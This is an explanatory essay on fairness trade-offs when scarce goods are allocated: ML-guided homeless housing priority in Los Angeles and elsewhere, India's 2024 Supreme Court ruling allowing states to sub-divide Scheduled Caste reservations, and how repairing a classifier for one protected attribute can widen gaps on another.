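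In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024), a separate project in the same county, the researchers aimed for a higher true-positive rate for Black people than for white people, meaning that the model would select a larger share of the Black people who would become homeless. On average, 60% of those who would become homeless were Black, compared with 14% of the county's population. When two of the models each selected 100 people for help, their true-positive rates for Black people were 1.34 and 1.14 times those for white people. At the first ratio, a model that selected 20% of the white people about to become homeless would select about 27% of the Black people about to become homeless. The researchers consider this fair because it offsets Black people's larger risk of homelessness, but it gives a white tenant who is about to lose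 a home a lower chance of help than a Black tenant in the same position.

### When a priority for one group moves another

A priority rule can shift places between groups that are not named in it. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used the October 2024 shelter population of a large North American city to calculate the effect of giving families priority over single adults. Refugee claimants were more likely than other homeless people to be in families, so they gained from the rule and the others lost.

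With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees would get a home, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. The gap is only 1.1 percentage points, but it makes refugees 26% more likely to get one. If the city instead reserved 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults, refugees' advantage would fall to 13%. The weights were arbitrary, and the calculation assumes that everyone in a category has an equal chance, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than the city's actual policy.

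Non-refugees lose out as a side effect of helping families. Whether a city can avoid this depends on its goal. If it wants to house families first, it could give more of the available homes to non-refugee families, but refugee families would then lose out. Reserving homes for single adults helps more non-refugees at the expense of families.

### Choosing by predicted benefit in Los Angeles

Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, designed a policy that accounts for both benefit and scarcity. The policy sets a "price" for each type of housing, which is roughly the benefit that someone else would lose if this person took the place. It then puts each person in the queue where their predicted outcome minus the price is highest. As homes become available, they go to the people at the front of each queue.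 In the 30-place example, any price between 0.2 and 0.4 would put all of B's households, and no others, in the queue for housing.

Tang and colleagues used records of 63,764 people who took the VI-SPDAT between 2015 and 2019. They built the policy from the first three years and tested it on the last two. If nobody had received housing, a predicted 54.3% would have avoided returning to homelessness within two years. The real assignments raised this to 59.5%, and the new policy raised it to 62.5%, or about 500 more people a year.

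They then required that non-white groups receive each type of housing at least as often as white people. The total fell by only 0.02 percentage points. This may be because many people near the margin would benefit about equally, so the policy can change who gets a place without losing much. In the invented example, by contrast, moving a place from B to C loses three-quarters of its benefit.

Without this requirement, the policy gave Black people slightly fewer supportive housing places, relative to white people, than they had actually received. But it improved predicted outcomes for Black, Hispanic and white people, so a group's share of places can be a poor guide to how well its members do.

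The fourth group, "Other", combined American Indian, Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial people with those who didn't know their race. Tang and colleagues do not report an improvement for this group, and their predictions for it were less reliable because it was small. Outcomes for American Indian people could have worsened without this showing in the result for the whole group.

The most vulnerable people in these data also tended to benefit most from housing, so maximising the total benefit did not mean neglecting them. Where that is true, whether to prioritise need or benefit matters much less than in the example, where C's households start out worse off than A's but gain the least.

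Decision-makers disagree about which kind of equality to aim for. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, showed two versions of the policy to 13 people who influence housing priorities in Los Angeles. One version gave racial groups equal access to supportive housing, and the other gave them equal rates of leaving homelessness. One participant preferred equal access because a model trained on past decisions might underserve Latino and Asian people. Another objected that not everyone needs supportive housing.

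### What if the predictions are wrong?

Every rule that depends on benefit requires estimates of how people would fare under services they did not receive. Several of the Los Angeles policymakers distrusted the data behind these estimates. They told Johnston and colleagues that caseworkers often failed to update records, that some clients exaggerated their answers to get housing, and that agencies rarely checked how people did after moving in. One said that outreach teams reached too few Hispanic people relative to their share of the homeless population, which may leave many of them out of the data.

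The results from Mashiat and colleagues have a similar problem. Their model predicts that emergency shelter is the best service for 17% of households with children. That may be true, or the model may predict it because caseworkers sent families to shelters when those families had fewer problems than the records showed. If predictions are noisy, the difference between a household's best and worst predicted outcomes will also tend to be too large. A group with noisier predictions would then appear to respond more strongly to services.

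In the 30-place example, suppose a place raises B's chance of staying housed only from 0.3 to 0.4, a gain of 0.1 rather than the estimated 0.4. Giving B all the places would then keep 45 households housed, compared with 46 under equal places. Equal places do better only if B's true gain is below 0.15, less than half the estimate.

The same error can give a group more places under one rule and fewer under another. If the planner revised B's gain from 0.4 to 0.2, minimax would give B all 30 places instead of 18, because B would need more help to catch up. The shortfall rule would give B 15 instead of 20, because B would have less to gain from full service.

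Uncertainty is a good reason to test predictions and avoid rules that depend heavily on small differences, but it does not remove the conflict. Giving groups equal places requires no predictions, but it will still produce unequal improvements if the groups respond differently. The identity behind the proof also holds for the true outcomes, however badly a model estimates them.

*Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes that agencies gather better evidence of how much housing helps by randomising priority in the queue while they continue to allocate homes. The researchers tested the method using ten years of data on 2,317 people in a large American county. But they simulated the outcomes and assumed that housing helped everyone equally, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect differences between groups. Measuring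 those differences may require many more people, especially when the groups are small.

### What more places would change

Many people would say that the real problem is the shortage, and that arguing about how to divide 30 places distracts from building more. In the example, 90 places would serve everyone, so no group would have to give up a place for another. The total would rise to 63 households, from 54 under the best division of 30 places.

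This is a strong argument for more housing, but the city must still decide who gets the next place while there are too few. If it had 60 places and wanted to keep as many households housed as possible, it would serve everyone in A and B and nobody in C. Even with 90 places, 80% of A's households would stay housed, compared with 70% of B's and 60% of C's. Closing those gaps would require better services for B and C, such as more help with health or work, not just more places.

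Los Angeles doesn't have nearly enough housing for its homeless residents. More than 72,000 people are homeless in the county on any given night, according to the news site LAist (Wagner, 2026). Black residents make up 9% of the county's population and 31% of its homeless people (Los Angeles County, 2025). The supply may also shrink. LAHSA, the city's homeless services authority, reported that the federal housing department announced on June 11, 2026 that it would immediately suspend all funding to LAHSA and the wider network it leads. Moon and Guha calculated that the relative gap between refugees and other homeless people was largest when housing was scarcest.

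## Dividing reserved places among India's Scheduled Castes

India reserves a share of government jobs and college places for the Scheduled Castes, groups long treated as untouchable. Some of these castes get far more of the places than others, so several states have divided the reserved share to give the less successful castes places of their own. As with housing for homeless households, giving more to one group leaves less for another. Every caste involved has a history of severe discrimination, so nobody can defend the loss here by saying that it falls on an advantaged group.

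### One list, many castes

Under Article 341 of the constitution, the President of India draws up a list of Scheduled Castes for each state, and only Parliament can then add or remove a caste. Articles 15 and 16 allow states to reserve places for the castes on the list. Punjab reserves 25% of the government posts it fills by direct recruitment. Karnataka reserves 17% of posts and college places, and Telangana 15%.

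The castes on a list can differ greatly from one another. In Andhra Pradesh, the Malas were traditionally weavers and the Madigas leather workers, an occupation with lower status. In 1961, 10% of Malas were literate, compared with 5.1% of Madigas, and by 1971 the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%. A study of 1,589 villages in Gujarat found that higher-ranking Scheduled Castes practised untouchability against lower-ranking ones. Someone from a lower-ranking caste could receive water in a higher-ranking caste's home in only 12% of the villages.

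The Supreme Court of India cited these figures in *The State of Punjab & Ors. Versus Davinder Singh & Ors* (2024), when it ruled that states may divide the reserved share. One of the judges, B. R. Gavai, also cited a national commission's 2008 report, which found that only four or five of the 60 castes on Andhra Pradesh's list had benefited from reservation. This count is only a rough guide to how many people missed out, because some castes are tiny. In neighbouring Telangana, the 15 castes that the state considers most disadvantaged make up only 3.3% of the Scheduled Caste population.

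### Punjab's preference and the 2004 ruling

In 1975 Punjab gave half of its Scheduled Caste places to Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs and the other half to the remaining castes, as Sharma (2025) recounts in *The State of Punjab & Ors. vs. Davinder Singh & Ors*. Many in the two preferred groups traditionally worked as sweepers and scavengers. Punjab told the Supreme Court that the two groups made up 41.9% of the state's Scheduled Caste population but held a disproportionately small share of public jobs.

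Other states followed. In 1994 Haryana divided its Scheduled Castes into two blocks, each with half of the reserved vacancies. In 2000 Andhra Pradesh divided its 15% reservation among four groups, which received 1%, 7%, 6% and 1%.

In 2004 five Supreme Court judges unanimously struck down the Andhra Pradesh law in *E.V. Chinnaiah v. State of Andhra Pradesh*. They held that the castes on the President's list form a single class, so a state that divides them is altering a list that only Parliament may change. They said the state could instead offer extra training to castes that were not getting their share of the benefits.

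The High Court of Punjab and Haryana then cancelled both states' schemes. Punjab restored the preference by law in 2006, this time offering half of the places first to Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs, "if available". The High Court struck down that law in 2010. Punjab appealed, and the case eventually reached a bench of seven Supreme Court judges (Supreme Court Observer, *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories*).

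### Why six judges allowed subdivision

On 1 August 2024 the court overruled *Chinnaiah* by six votes to one. Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud reasoned that the constitution's guarantee of equality lets a state treat people differently when their situations differ in a way that matters to the law's purpose. He concluded from historical evidence and studies of village life that the Scheduled Castes were not all in the same situation.

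He then considered whether subdivision changes the President's list. In his view, the list only identifies which castes qualify for benefits and does not imply that they are equally disadvantaged. A state may therefore divide the places among the listed castes as long as every caste can still compete for some of them.

The judges also relied on *Indra Sawhney*, a 1992 decision by nine judges that had allowed states to divide the Other Backward Classes, a separate and generally less disadvantaged category, into "backward" and "more backward". One of the judges in that case had warned that if only the most backward groups had reserved places, the best-off groups would win the open places, the worst-off would take the reserved ones, and those in between would get nothing. Gavai used this warning to argue that a state must leave places for the larger class as well as for the group it favours.

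Justice Bela Trivedi dissented. She accepted that subdivision does not add a caste to the list or remove one. But she argued that every caste on the list has the same special status, and that a quota for some castes deprives the others of reserved places to the same extent. In her view, a state that did this would in effect be changing the list, which the constitution forbids it to do. She also pointed out that the court in *Indra Sawhney* had expressly left the Scheduled Castes out of its discussion of excluding better-off people from reservation.

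Trivedi is right that the other castes lose places when the total is fixed. Gavai wrote that the benefit "is not being taken away from them" because only part of it goes to the more disadvantaged castes. The other castes do remain eligible, but they can expect to win fewer places. The majority would have a better argument if it claimed that this loss is justified, which depends on evidence about the castes involved.

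### What a state must show

The ruling requires a state to support any subdivision with data. The state must show that the castes it favours are more socially backward than the others on the list, that they have too little representation in the state's services, and that their backwardness is the cause. Courts can review the evidence if someone challenges the scheme.

The court asks whether representation is "effective", so counting employees is not enough. Suppose a caste has 10% of the population and 10% of government jobs, but nearly all of those jobs are in the lowest grades. Despite its proportionate share, the caste has little authority within the government. Chandrachud considered this a form of inadequate representation.

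The court also limited how far a state can go:

- It may give some castes first call on a fixed part of the reserved places, and let other Scheduled Castes take whatever is left unfilled.
- It may keep a fixed part exclusively for some castes and carry unfilled places forward to later years.
- It may not give some castes first call on all the reserved places, or exclusive use of them, because the others could end up with none.
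- It must group together castes with comparable levels of backwardness, so it cannot give every caste its own quota.

These limits guarantee every caste a chance to compete, but not any particular number of places. If a state set aside 14 of 15 places for one group, the others could still compete for the last one. The only obstacle to such a division would be the requirement for evidence.

In October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to restore Andhra Pradesh's 34% reservation for Backward Classes in local elections. It agreed with the state's High Court that the empirical data needed to justify the quota were lacking, according to the Hindustan Times report *Andhra loses Supreme Court battle over 34% Backward Classes quota* (2026). This was a different kind of quota, but the ruling suggests that courts take requirements for such data seriously.

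### How states have divided the quota

Haryana announced in November 2024 that it would subdivide its quota. Telangana's law took effect on 14 April 2025, after a commission led by retired High Court judge Shameem Akther recommended dividing the state's 59 Scheduled Castes into three groups. The News Minute's *Telangana notifies SC sub-categorisation Act on Ambedkar Jayanti* gives the groups' sizes and quotas. The last column below shows each quota as a share of the 15% total.

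| Group | Castes | Share of Scheduled Caste population | Quota, as a share of all places | Quota, as a share of Scheduled Caste places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I (most disadvantaged) | 15 | 3.3% | 1% | 6.7% |
| II (moderately benefited) | 18 | 62.7% | 9% | 60.0% |
| III (relatively better off) | 26 | 34.0% | 5% | 33.3% |

Telangana gives Groups II and III almost exactly their population shares of the reserved places, and gives Group I twice its share. Group III therefore loses places only to the extent that it previously won more than its population share.

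Andhra Pradesh also divides 15% among three groups, at 1%, 6.5% and 7.5%, under *The Andhra Pradesh Scheduled Castes (Sub-Classification) Act, 2025*. Because 6.5% and 7.5% of 100 posts are not whole numbers, the state assigns posts to groups over a cycle of 200, with 13 for Group II and 15 for Group III.

*The Karnataka Scheduled Castes (Sub-Classification) Bill, 2025*, proposed dividing the 17% of places reserved for Scheduled Castes among three categories, at 6%, 6% and 5%. Category C has 63 castes, and the bill reserves at least one-fifth of its places for 59 of them. The other four castes can take those places if no eligible candidate from the 59 is available. This quota within a quota addresses the problem that, after any subdivision, the most successful castes in each group can still win most of its places. But it guarantees only one place in every hundred overall, shared among 59 castes.

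Mala Mahanadu, an organisation that represents the Malas, soon challenged Telangana's law in the High Court, arguing that the state had relied on a one-man commission and on data from the 2011 census, as Hyderabad News Hunt reported in *Mala Mahanadu files petition in High Court over SC sub-categorisation* (2025). Its lawyer told the court that the state had not produced empirical data on the backwardness and representation of particular castes, according to The Siasat Daily. On 14 May 2025 the court ordered the state to file a detailed reply and postponed the hearing to 10 June, but declined to interfere with college admissions in the meantime, The Siasat Daily's *HC directs Telangana govt to file counters on SC Subclassification Act* reported.

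The objection about data is serious under the 2024 ruling. Census figures can show whether each group's quota is proportional to its population, but a state must also show who holds its jobs and at what level.

### Fifteen places and three groups

Suppose a state has 15 reserved places and uses Telangana's sub-quotas of 1 for Group I, 9 for Group II and 5 for Group III. The other numbers are invented. If the state fills the places by examination rank alone, Group I gets none, Group II gets 6 and Group III gets 9. With the sub-quotas, Group I gains 1 place, Group II gains 3 and Group III loses 4.

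If we count only places, and not how much each one helps, the other two groups can gain only if Group III loses. But if a group has too few qualified candidates to fill its quota, who gains and who loses depends on what the state does with the unfilled places.

| Rule and candidates | Group I | Group II | Group III | Empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank alone | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Sub-quotas, enough candidates in every group | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
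| Only 7 qualify in Group II, places carried forward | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Only 7 qualify in Group II, places pass to the next group | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Nobody qualifies in Group I, place passes to the next group | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

In the third row, Group III has lost four places, but the other groups have gained only two between them, and two are empty. If we consider only this year, half of Group III's loss is avoidable, because giving it the two empty places would hurt nobody.

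Over several years, Group II may benefit from the two places Group III lost. If the state carries them forward, Group II can win 11 places next year, provided it has 11 qualified candidates. But if only seven people in Group II qualify every year, two more places go unused each year and nobody benefits.

Passing places on avoids this waste, but Group II then loses them permanently. An employer who would rather hire from Group III may also make less effort to find candidates from Group II. And the places may not return to the group that lost them. In the last row, Group I's place goes to Group II, so Group III still has four fewer places than it would have by rank alone.

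Telangana combines the two approaches. According to the Deccan Chronicle, if a group has no eligible candidate, the place goes to the next Scheduled Caste group, and if it is still unfilled, the state carries it forward instead of giving it to other castes. Haryana's 1994 scheme let either block take the other's unfilled places. Andhra Pradesh's new Act leaves the procedure to later rules.

### Which places to fill first

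Scheduled Caste candidates can also win open places, for which everyone competes. The number of places they get depends on whether the state fills the open or the reserved ones first.

Suppose there are ten jobs, six open and four reserved. The six Scheduled Caste candidates finish 3rd, 5th, 11th, 12th, 13th and 14th in the examination. Those in 3rd, 5th and 11th are from Group III, those in 12th and 13th from Group II, and the one in 14th from Group I. The example leaves out sub-quotas to isolate the effect of the order.

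| Procedure | Group I | Group II | Group III | Other castes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reservation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Reserved places first | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Open places first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the state fills the reserved places first, the candidates in 3rd and 5th use up two of them, although they would have won open places anyway. If it fills the open places first, these two candidates take open places, and all four reserved places go to people who need them. Filling the open places first therefore adds two Scheduled Caste candidates, the same number as raising the reserved places from four to six and still filling those first.

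Both extra jobs go to Groups I and II, the less successful Scheduled Castes. Group III gets three jobs either way, because its strongest candidates move to open places and leave reserved places for candidates from the other groups. The extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other castes, which may include disadvantaged ones such as the Other Backward Classes.

Under its caste reservations, India fills open places before reserved ones. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (2023) analyses this approach. Boston reserved half of each school's places for children who lived within walking distance, but filled the reserved places first. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reserve Design* that this order largely cancelled the intended advantage for local children. Boston eventually abolished the reservation.

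The order also affects how to interpret sub-quotas. If Group III wins 5 reserved places and 3 open ones, its total is 8. Comparing only the reserved places would make the group look worse off than it is.

### People who qualify in more than one way

Indian law calls reservations for castes and tribes "vertical". It calls those for groups such as women and people with disabilities "horizontal" because they apply within each vertical category, so some of the Scheduled Caste places may be reserved for women.

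These reservations are minimum guarantees, so women who would have won a place anyway count towards them, whereas Scheduled Caste candidates who win open places do not count towards the caste quota. For example, a state might have ten Scheduled Caste places and guarantee three of them to women. If four women are among the ten best candidates, the guarantee has no effect. If only one woman is among them, the two next-best women replace the two lowest-ranked men in that ten.

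A guarantee for women also applies to the open places, and for years some authorities let only women from outside the reserved categories use it there. A Scheduled Caste woman could therefore lose an open place to a woman with a lower score from an advantaged caste. The Supreme Court rejected this practice in *Saurav Yadav* (2020). Sönmez and Yenmez, in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021), show that the ruling leaves only one lawful procedure when nobody qualifies for more than one horizontal reservation. The state first fills the open places from all applicants, meeting the guarantees there, then does the same within each reserved category.

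Deciding who should get the places is harder when someone qualifies for more than one guaranteed place. Suppose there are three Scheduled Caste places, with one guaranteed to a woman and one to a person with a disability. The candidates, from best to worst, are two men without disabilities, a woman with a disability, a man with a disability and a woman without a disability.

If the woman with a disability counts towards both guarantees, she satisfies them on her own, and the two top-ranked men take the other places. If she can count towards only one, say the guarantee for women, the man with a disability takes the second guaranteed place. That leaves one place for the two top-ranked men, so the second-ranked man loses his to the man with a disability, who ranked two positions lower.

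*Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) counts each person towards every guarantee they satisfy. It notes that counting each person only once may bring in more people from the protected groups, but possibly with less regard for merit. In this example, the person excluded as a result also belongs to a Scheduled Caste. With three places, any counting rule that includes him must exclude the man with a disability or the top-ranked candidate.

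### The case made by castes that lose places

Lawyers for the castes opposed to subdivision told the Supreme Court that all Scheduled Castes share the historical injustice of untouchability, so a state should not rank them. The evidence from Gujarat and Andhra Pradesh counts against the claim that their situations are alike, but it does not show that the castes at the top of the list have overcome discrimination. A Mala applicant who loses a place may still face prejudice from most of the population, even though Madigas are worse off.

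Gavai was less sympathetic to the opponents, comparing them to people who struggle to get into a crowded railway carriage and then try to keep everyone else out. The comparison fits castes that have won most of the reserved places for decades, but it doesn't fit every person in them. Some applicants in Group III come from families in which no one has ever held a government job.

Another remedy would exclude the "creamy layer", the most advanced members of a disadvantaged class, from reserved places. Gavai and another judge, Vikram Nath, said this principle should apply to the Scheduled Castes. Gavai asked whether a senior civil servant's child should compete on the same terms as a child from a village school. Excluding such applicants could free places for poorer people in every group, but it would not guarantee any to Group I, since poorer members of Group III might still outrank its candidates.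 Punjab also argued that economic success does not end the social discrimination that members of these castes face.

Telangana did not adopt such an exclusion, and a separate petition asks the High Court to declare the law unconstitutional for that reason, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana SC Act*.

The opponents also feared that parties in power would favour whichever castes could win them votes. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution, had given Parliament control of the list of Scheduled Castes to keep politics out of it. The majority replied that courts can strike down a division that lacks evidence. Such review protects the losing castes only if courts examine the data closely and act in time. Telangana's colleges kept admitting students while the challenge to the state's law was pending.

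The Siasat Daily's *Telangana Assembly passes historic SC Categorisation Bill* reports that Telangana's health minister said during the debate that the bill would affect only 178,914 people, or 3.43% of the state's Scheduled Caste population. The number of people whose chances may change must be larger, because the law divides the quota among all 59 castes. If Group III wins fewer places, this affects anyone in its 26 castes who might have applied.

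Extra training, which the judges in *Chinnaiah* recommended, would not avoid the conflict either. If training helped Madigas rank higher, they would win more of the 15 places and other castes would win fewer. Training could still reduce the number of places left empty for lack of qualified candidates, and opponents might find it easier to accept losing places to people who outranked them.

Only a larger quota could prevent Group III from losing places. In the 15-place example, the quota would have to grow to 19 places to give Groups I and II their sub-quotas and leave Group III with nine. Telangana has promised to increase the Scheduled Castes' share if the next census shows their population has grown, according to The Pioneer's *Telangana first state to implement Scheduled Castes categorisation, issues orders*. Unless the state also created new jobs and college places, the four extra places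 would have to come from open competition or another reserved category, and some of the people who lost them would also be disadvantaged.

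## Repairing a classifier for one attribute at a time

A lender that finds its credit model unfair to women will often repair it for sex and leave race and age alone. Most fairness measures encourage this because they deal with only one attribute. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures, 14 of which are of this kind. But every woman also has a race and an age, so a repair for sex can change outcomes for racial groups.

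Repairing a lender's classifier for one attribute often shifts approvals from one disadvantaged group to another. This happens even though a lender, unlike a state filling reserved posts, can often approve as many people as it likes, and so doesn't have to approve fewer people from one group to approve more from another.

### Four groups and two gaps

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four intersectional groups: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. The sex gap below is men's approval rate minus women's, and the race gap is white applicants' rate minus non-white applicants'. The figures are percentages.

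| Decisions | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Sex gap | Race gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sex-only repair | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Joint repair | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| More approvals for white women | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The sex-only repair moves 20 approvals from non-white men to white women. This closes the sex gap but doubles the race gap, and non-white women, the worst-off group, gain no approvals. The joint repair moves 20 approvals from white men to non-white women and closes both gaps.

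If the lender makes exactly 160 approvals, every way of dividing them among the four groups is on the frontier. Non-white men's loss is therefore unavoidable in the strict sense, because the joint repair avoids it only by giving white men and white women fewer approvals than the sex-only repair does. But closing the sex gap didn't require taking approvals from non-white men, so their loss resulted from whose approvals the sex-only repair moved.

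In the last row, the lender approves 20 more white women and rejects nobody it had approved before. The race gap widens from 20 to 30 points, although no non-white applicant is worse off.

### Measures for intersectional groups

The usual intersectional measure is the difference between the best-off and worst-off intersectional groups. It is 40 points under the original model, still 40 after the sex-only repair, and zero after the joint repair. Someone who looked only at the sex gap would call the sex-only repair a complete success and miss the 40-point difference that remains.

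It doesn't show what kind of disadvantage remains, however. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, distinguish disadvantages that add up from those that arise only in combination. They measure the second kind by an interaction term, which here is

(white men) − (non-white men) − (white women) + (non-white women).

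Under the original model, the interaction term is 60 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 0. Being a woman lowers the approval rate by 20 points, being non-white lowers it by 20 points, and being both lowers it by 40. Now suppose the lender approves 60% of white men and non-white women but only 20% of non-white men and white women. The sex gap and the race gap are both zero, but the interaction term is 80, and the best-off and worst-off groups still differ by 40 points, as they did under the original model.

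Kanubala and Valera generated artificial loan data in which they controlled the source of the bias, then applied four published intersectional measures. The measures responded more strongly to disadvantages that add up than to those that exist only in combination. A repair designed to improve such a measure could therefore leave disadvantages that exist only in combination largely in place.

Intersectional groups also shrink quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with two values each give 32 groups, and some of those groups may have only a handful of members in a sample of 1,000 people. Chance alone will then produce a large difference between the best-off and worst-off groups.

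### Testing 11 repair methods

Chen and colleagues tested how often repairing a model for one attribute makes it less fair on another. They used five datasets: American census incomes, COMPAS, credit-card defaults and two years of an American medical survey. Each dataset has two protected attributes, either sex and race or sex and age. They repaired for each attribute separately and recorded the effect on the other, which gave two tasks per dataset and ten in total.

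For each task they trained four types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and measured three gaps: in favourable decisions, in true-positive rates, and in the average of true-positive and false-positive rates. (A false positive is a favourable decision for someone who doesn't qualify.) Each of the 11 methods was therefore tested in 120 scenarios, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

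Unfairness on the untargeted attribute rose in 57.5% of scenarios on average. The table shows the results for seven of the methods.

| Method | What it does | Scenarios in which untargeted unfairness rose | Scenarios with a large, statistically significant rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair-SMOTE | adds artificial training records to balance groups and outcomes | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject Option Classification | changes uncertain decisions | 85.0% | 68.3% |
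| Meta Fair Classifier | makes fairness on one attribute part of the training goal | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| FairMask | replaces the recorded attribute with a predicted one | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Reweighting | gives some training records more influence | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| MAAT | combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized Odds Processing | changes decisions to equalise error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |

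The 57.5% figure is less alarming than it sounds because a repair for sex that had no real effect on race would still change the measured race gap slightly by chance, widening it about half the time. Reweighting's 49.2% is about what chance would produce.

The last column is more informative. It averages 29.1%, and a few methods account for most of the harm. Even a "large" rise may be small in percentage points, because the test that Chen and colleagues used measures how clearly the repaired runs differ from the unrepaired ones. For example, a gap that reliably grew from 3 to 4 points would count as large.

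All these gaps are relative measures, so a wider race gap need not mean that non-white people received fewer favourable decisions.

### How a repair for sex harms non-white men

Reject Option Classification changes only low-confidence decisions, which are those near the boundary between approval and rejection. In this region, it tends to approve people from the disadvantaged group and reject people from the advantaged one. Chen and colleagues point out that non-white men and white women are often near the boundary, because each group has one attribute associated with high scores and one with low scores.

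In the four-group example, suppose 40 non-white men and 40 white women are near the boundary, and nobody from the other two groups is. The original model approves half of each group of 40. A repair for sex rejects all 40 of these men and approves all 40 of these women. Non-white men lose 20 approvals and white women gain 20, as in the sex-only repair.

If the lender then noticed the race gap and repaired it the same way, it would approve the 40 non-white men and reject the 40 white women. The race gap would close, and the sex gap would be 40 points. However often the lender alternated between the two repairs, each one would approve applicants from one of these groups and reject applicants from the other, and the approval rate for non-white women would stay at 20%.

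Fair-SMOTE causes harm at an earlier stage. It adds artificial records until men and women are balanced in the training data, and this can make the data less balanced by race.

Such harm should depend on how the two attributes overlap. If every woman were non-white and every man were white, closing the sex gap would close the race gap too. Chen and colleagues therefore expected less harm where people disadvantaged on one attribute tend to be disadvantaged on the other. Across the ten tasks, they found a rank correlation of −0.640 between this overlap and the share of scenarios in which unfairness on the untargeted attribute rose.

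| Dataset | Correlation between the two attributes | Scenarios in which untargeted unfairness rose (one figure per repaired attribute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit-card defaults | −0.069 | 84.1%, 76.5% |
| Medical survey, second year | −0.016 | 48.5%, 51.5% |
| Medical survey, first year | −0.015 | 74.2%, 64.4% |
| COMPAS | 0.068 | 40.9%, 33.3% |
| Census incomes | 0.101 | 44.7%, 56.8% |

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The ten tasks come from only five datasets, and averaging the two figures for each dataset weakens the rank correlation to −0.5, which five points could easily produce by chance. The two years of the medical survey have almost the same overlap but very different results. All five correlations are close to zero, so the study can't show what happens when two attributes overlap strongly.

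### Repairing both attributes together

Chen and colleagues also ran the methods on both attributes at once and measured the difference between the best-off and worst-off intersectional groups. Whether this helped depended on the method. MAAT reduced the difference in 98.3% of scenarios, FairMask in 93.3% and reweighting in 90.0%. Reject Option Classification reduced it in only 6.7%, and on average it increased the difference in favourable rates by 10 percentage points.

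Accuracy fell by 2.4% on average when the methods treated both attributes, only slightly more than the 2.1% when they treated one. The average loss in F1-score about doubled, from 0.8% with one attribute to 1.7% with both. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) with the true-positive rate, and Chen and colleagues average it over favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. In the medical data, about 17% of people are heavy users of health care, so a model that classified nobody as a heavy user would be 83% accurate but fail to identify any of them.

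The doubling is mostly due to one method, Prejudice Remover, whose F1 loss rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the average loss would have risen from about 0.6% to 0.9%. Four of the 11 methods, including reweighting, had a better F1-score when they treated both attributes than when they treated one.

A further comparison tested the 11 methods against a deliberately crude baseline, which narrows gaps by replacing a growing share of a model's decisions with the most common decision. When everyone gets the same decision, there is no gap, but the decisions no longer use anything the model learned. With two attributes to repair, the methods offered a better trade-off between fairness and performance than this baseline in only 52.4% of cases. In 18.4% of cases, they made both fairness and performance worse.

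### Later results

*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which used the same five datasets with six types of model, suggests that harm to the untargeted attribute depends mostly on the method. Repairing one attribute with Fair-SMOTE nearly doubled the gap in favourable rates for the other, and FairGenerate, which also creates artificial records, more than doubled it. The other five methods changed the untargeted gaps by less than 5% on average.

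One of those five, MirrorFair, trains a second model on a copy of the data with everyone's sex or race switched, then combines the two models' predictions. It reduced the targeted gap in favourable rates by 51% and the untargeted one by 1.5%. A lender can therefore narrow the sex gap considerably without widening the race gap. But these results come from a paper promoting MirrorFair, two versions of which are among the five, and the 1.5% is an average, so the untargeted gap may have widened in some tasks and narrowed in others.

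Some conflict also appears in image data. In *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025), repairing a model that detects smiles in photographs reduced the gap between the sexes by 0.189 but increased the gap between age groups by 0.033.

Unlike these results, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows which groups gained or lost in absolute terms. With one attribute and two groups, eight methods typically raised the disadvantaged group's favourable rate and lowered the advantaged group's, by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points on average depending on the method. Studies of image and text models had more often found levelling down.

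For two attributes, the researchers ranked the four intersectional groups by their share of favourable outcomes in the training data. They applied seven methods to 12 tasks, giving 84 results for each group.

| Group | Favourable rate rose significantly | Favourable rate fell significantly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 |

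The least favoured group almost never lost, but the second and third groups together lost in 37 of 168 results. These will often be the mixed groups, like non-white men and white women in the example, so a repair that covers both attributes can still leave a partly disadvantaged group with fewer favourable decisions than before.

The researchers then applied MirrorFair only to the two less favoured groups and kept the original decisions for the other two. The less favoured groups did as well as under the full repair in all 12 tasks. The most favoured group had a significantly higher favourable rate than under the full repair in eight tasks, and the second most favoured group did in six. Accuracy was about the same. By the usual gap measures, though, this version was often less fair than the full repair, because the better-off groups no longer lost anything.

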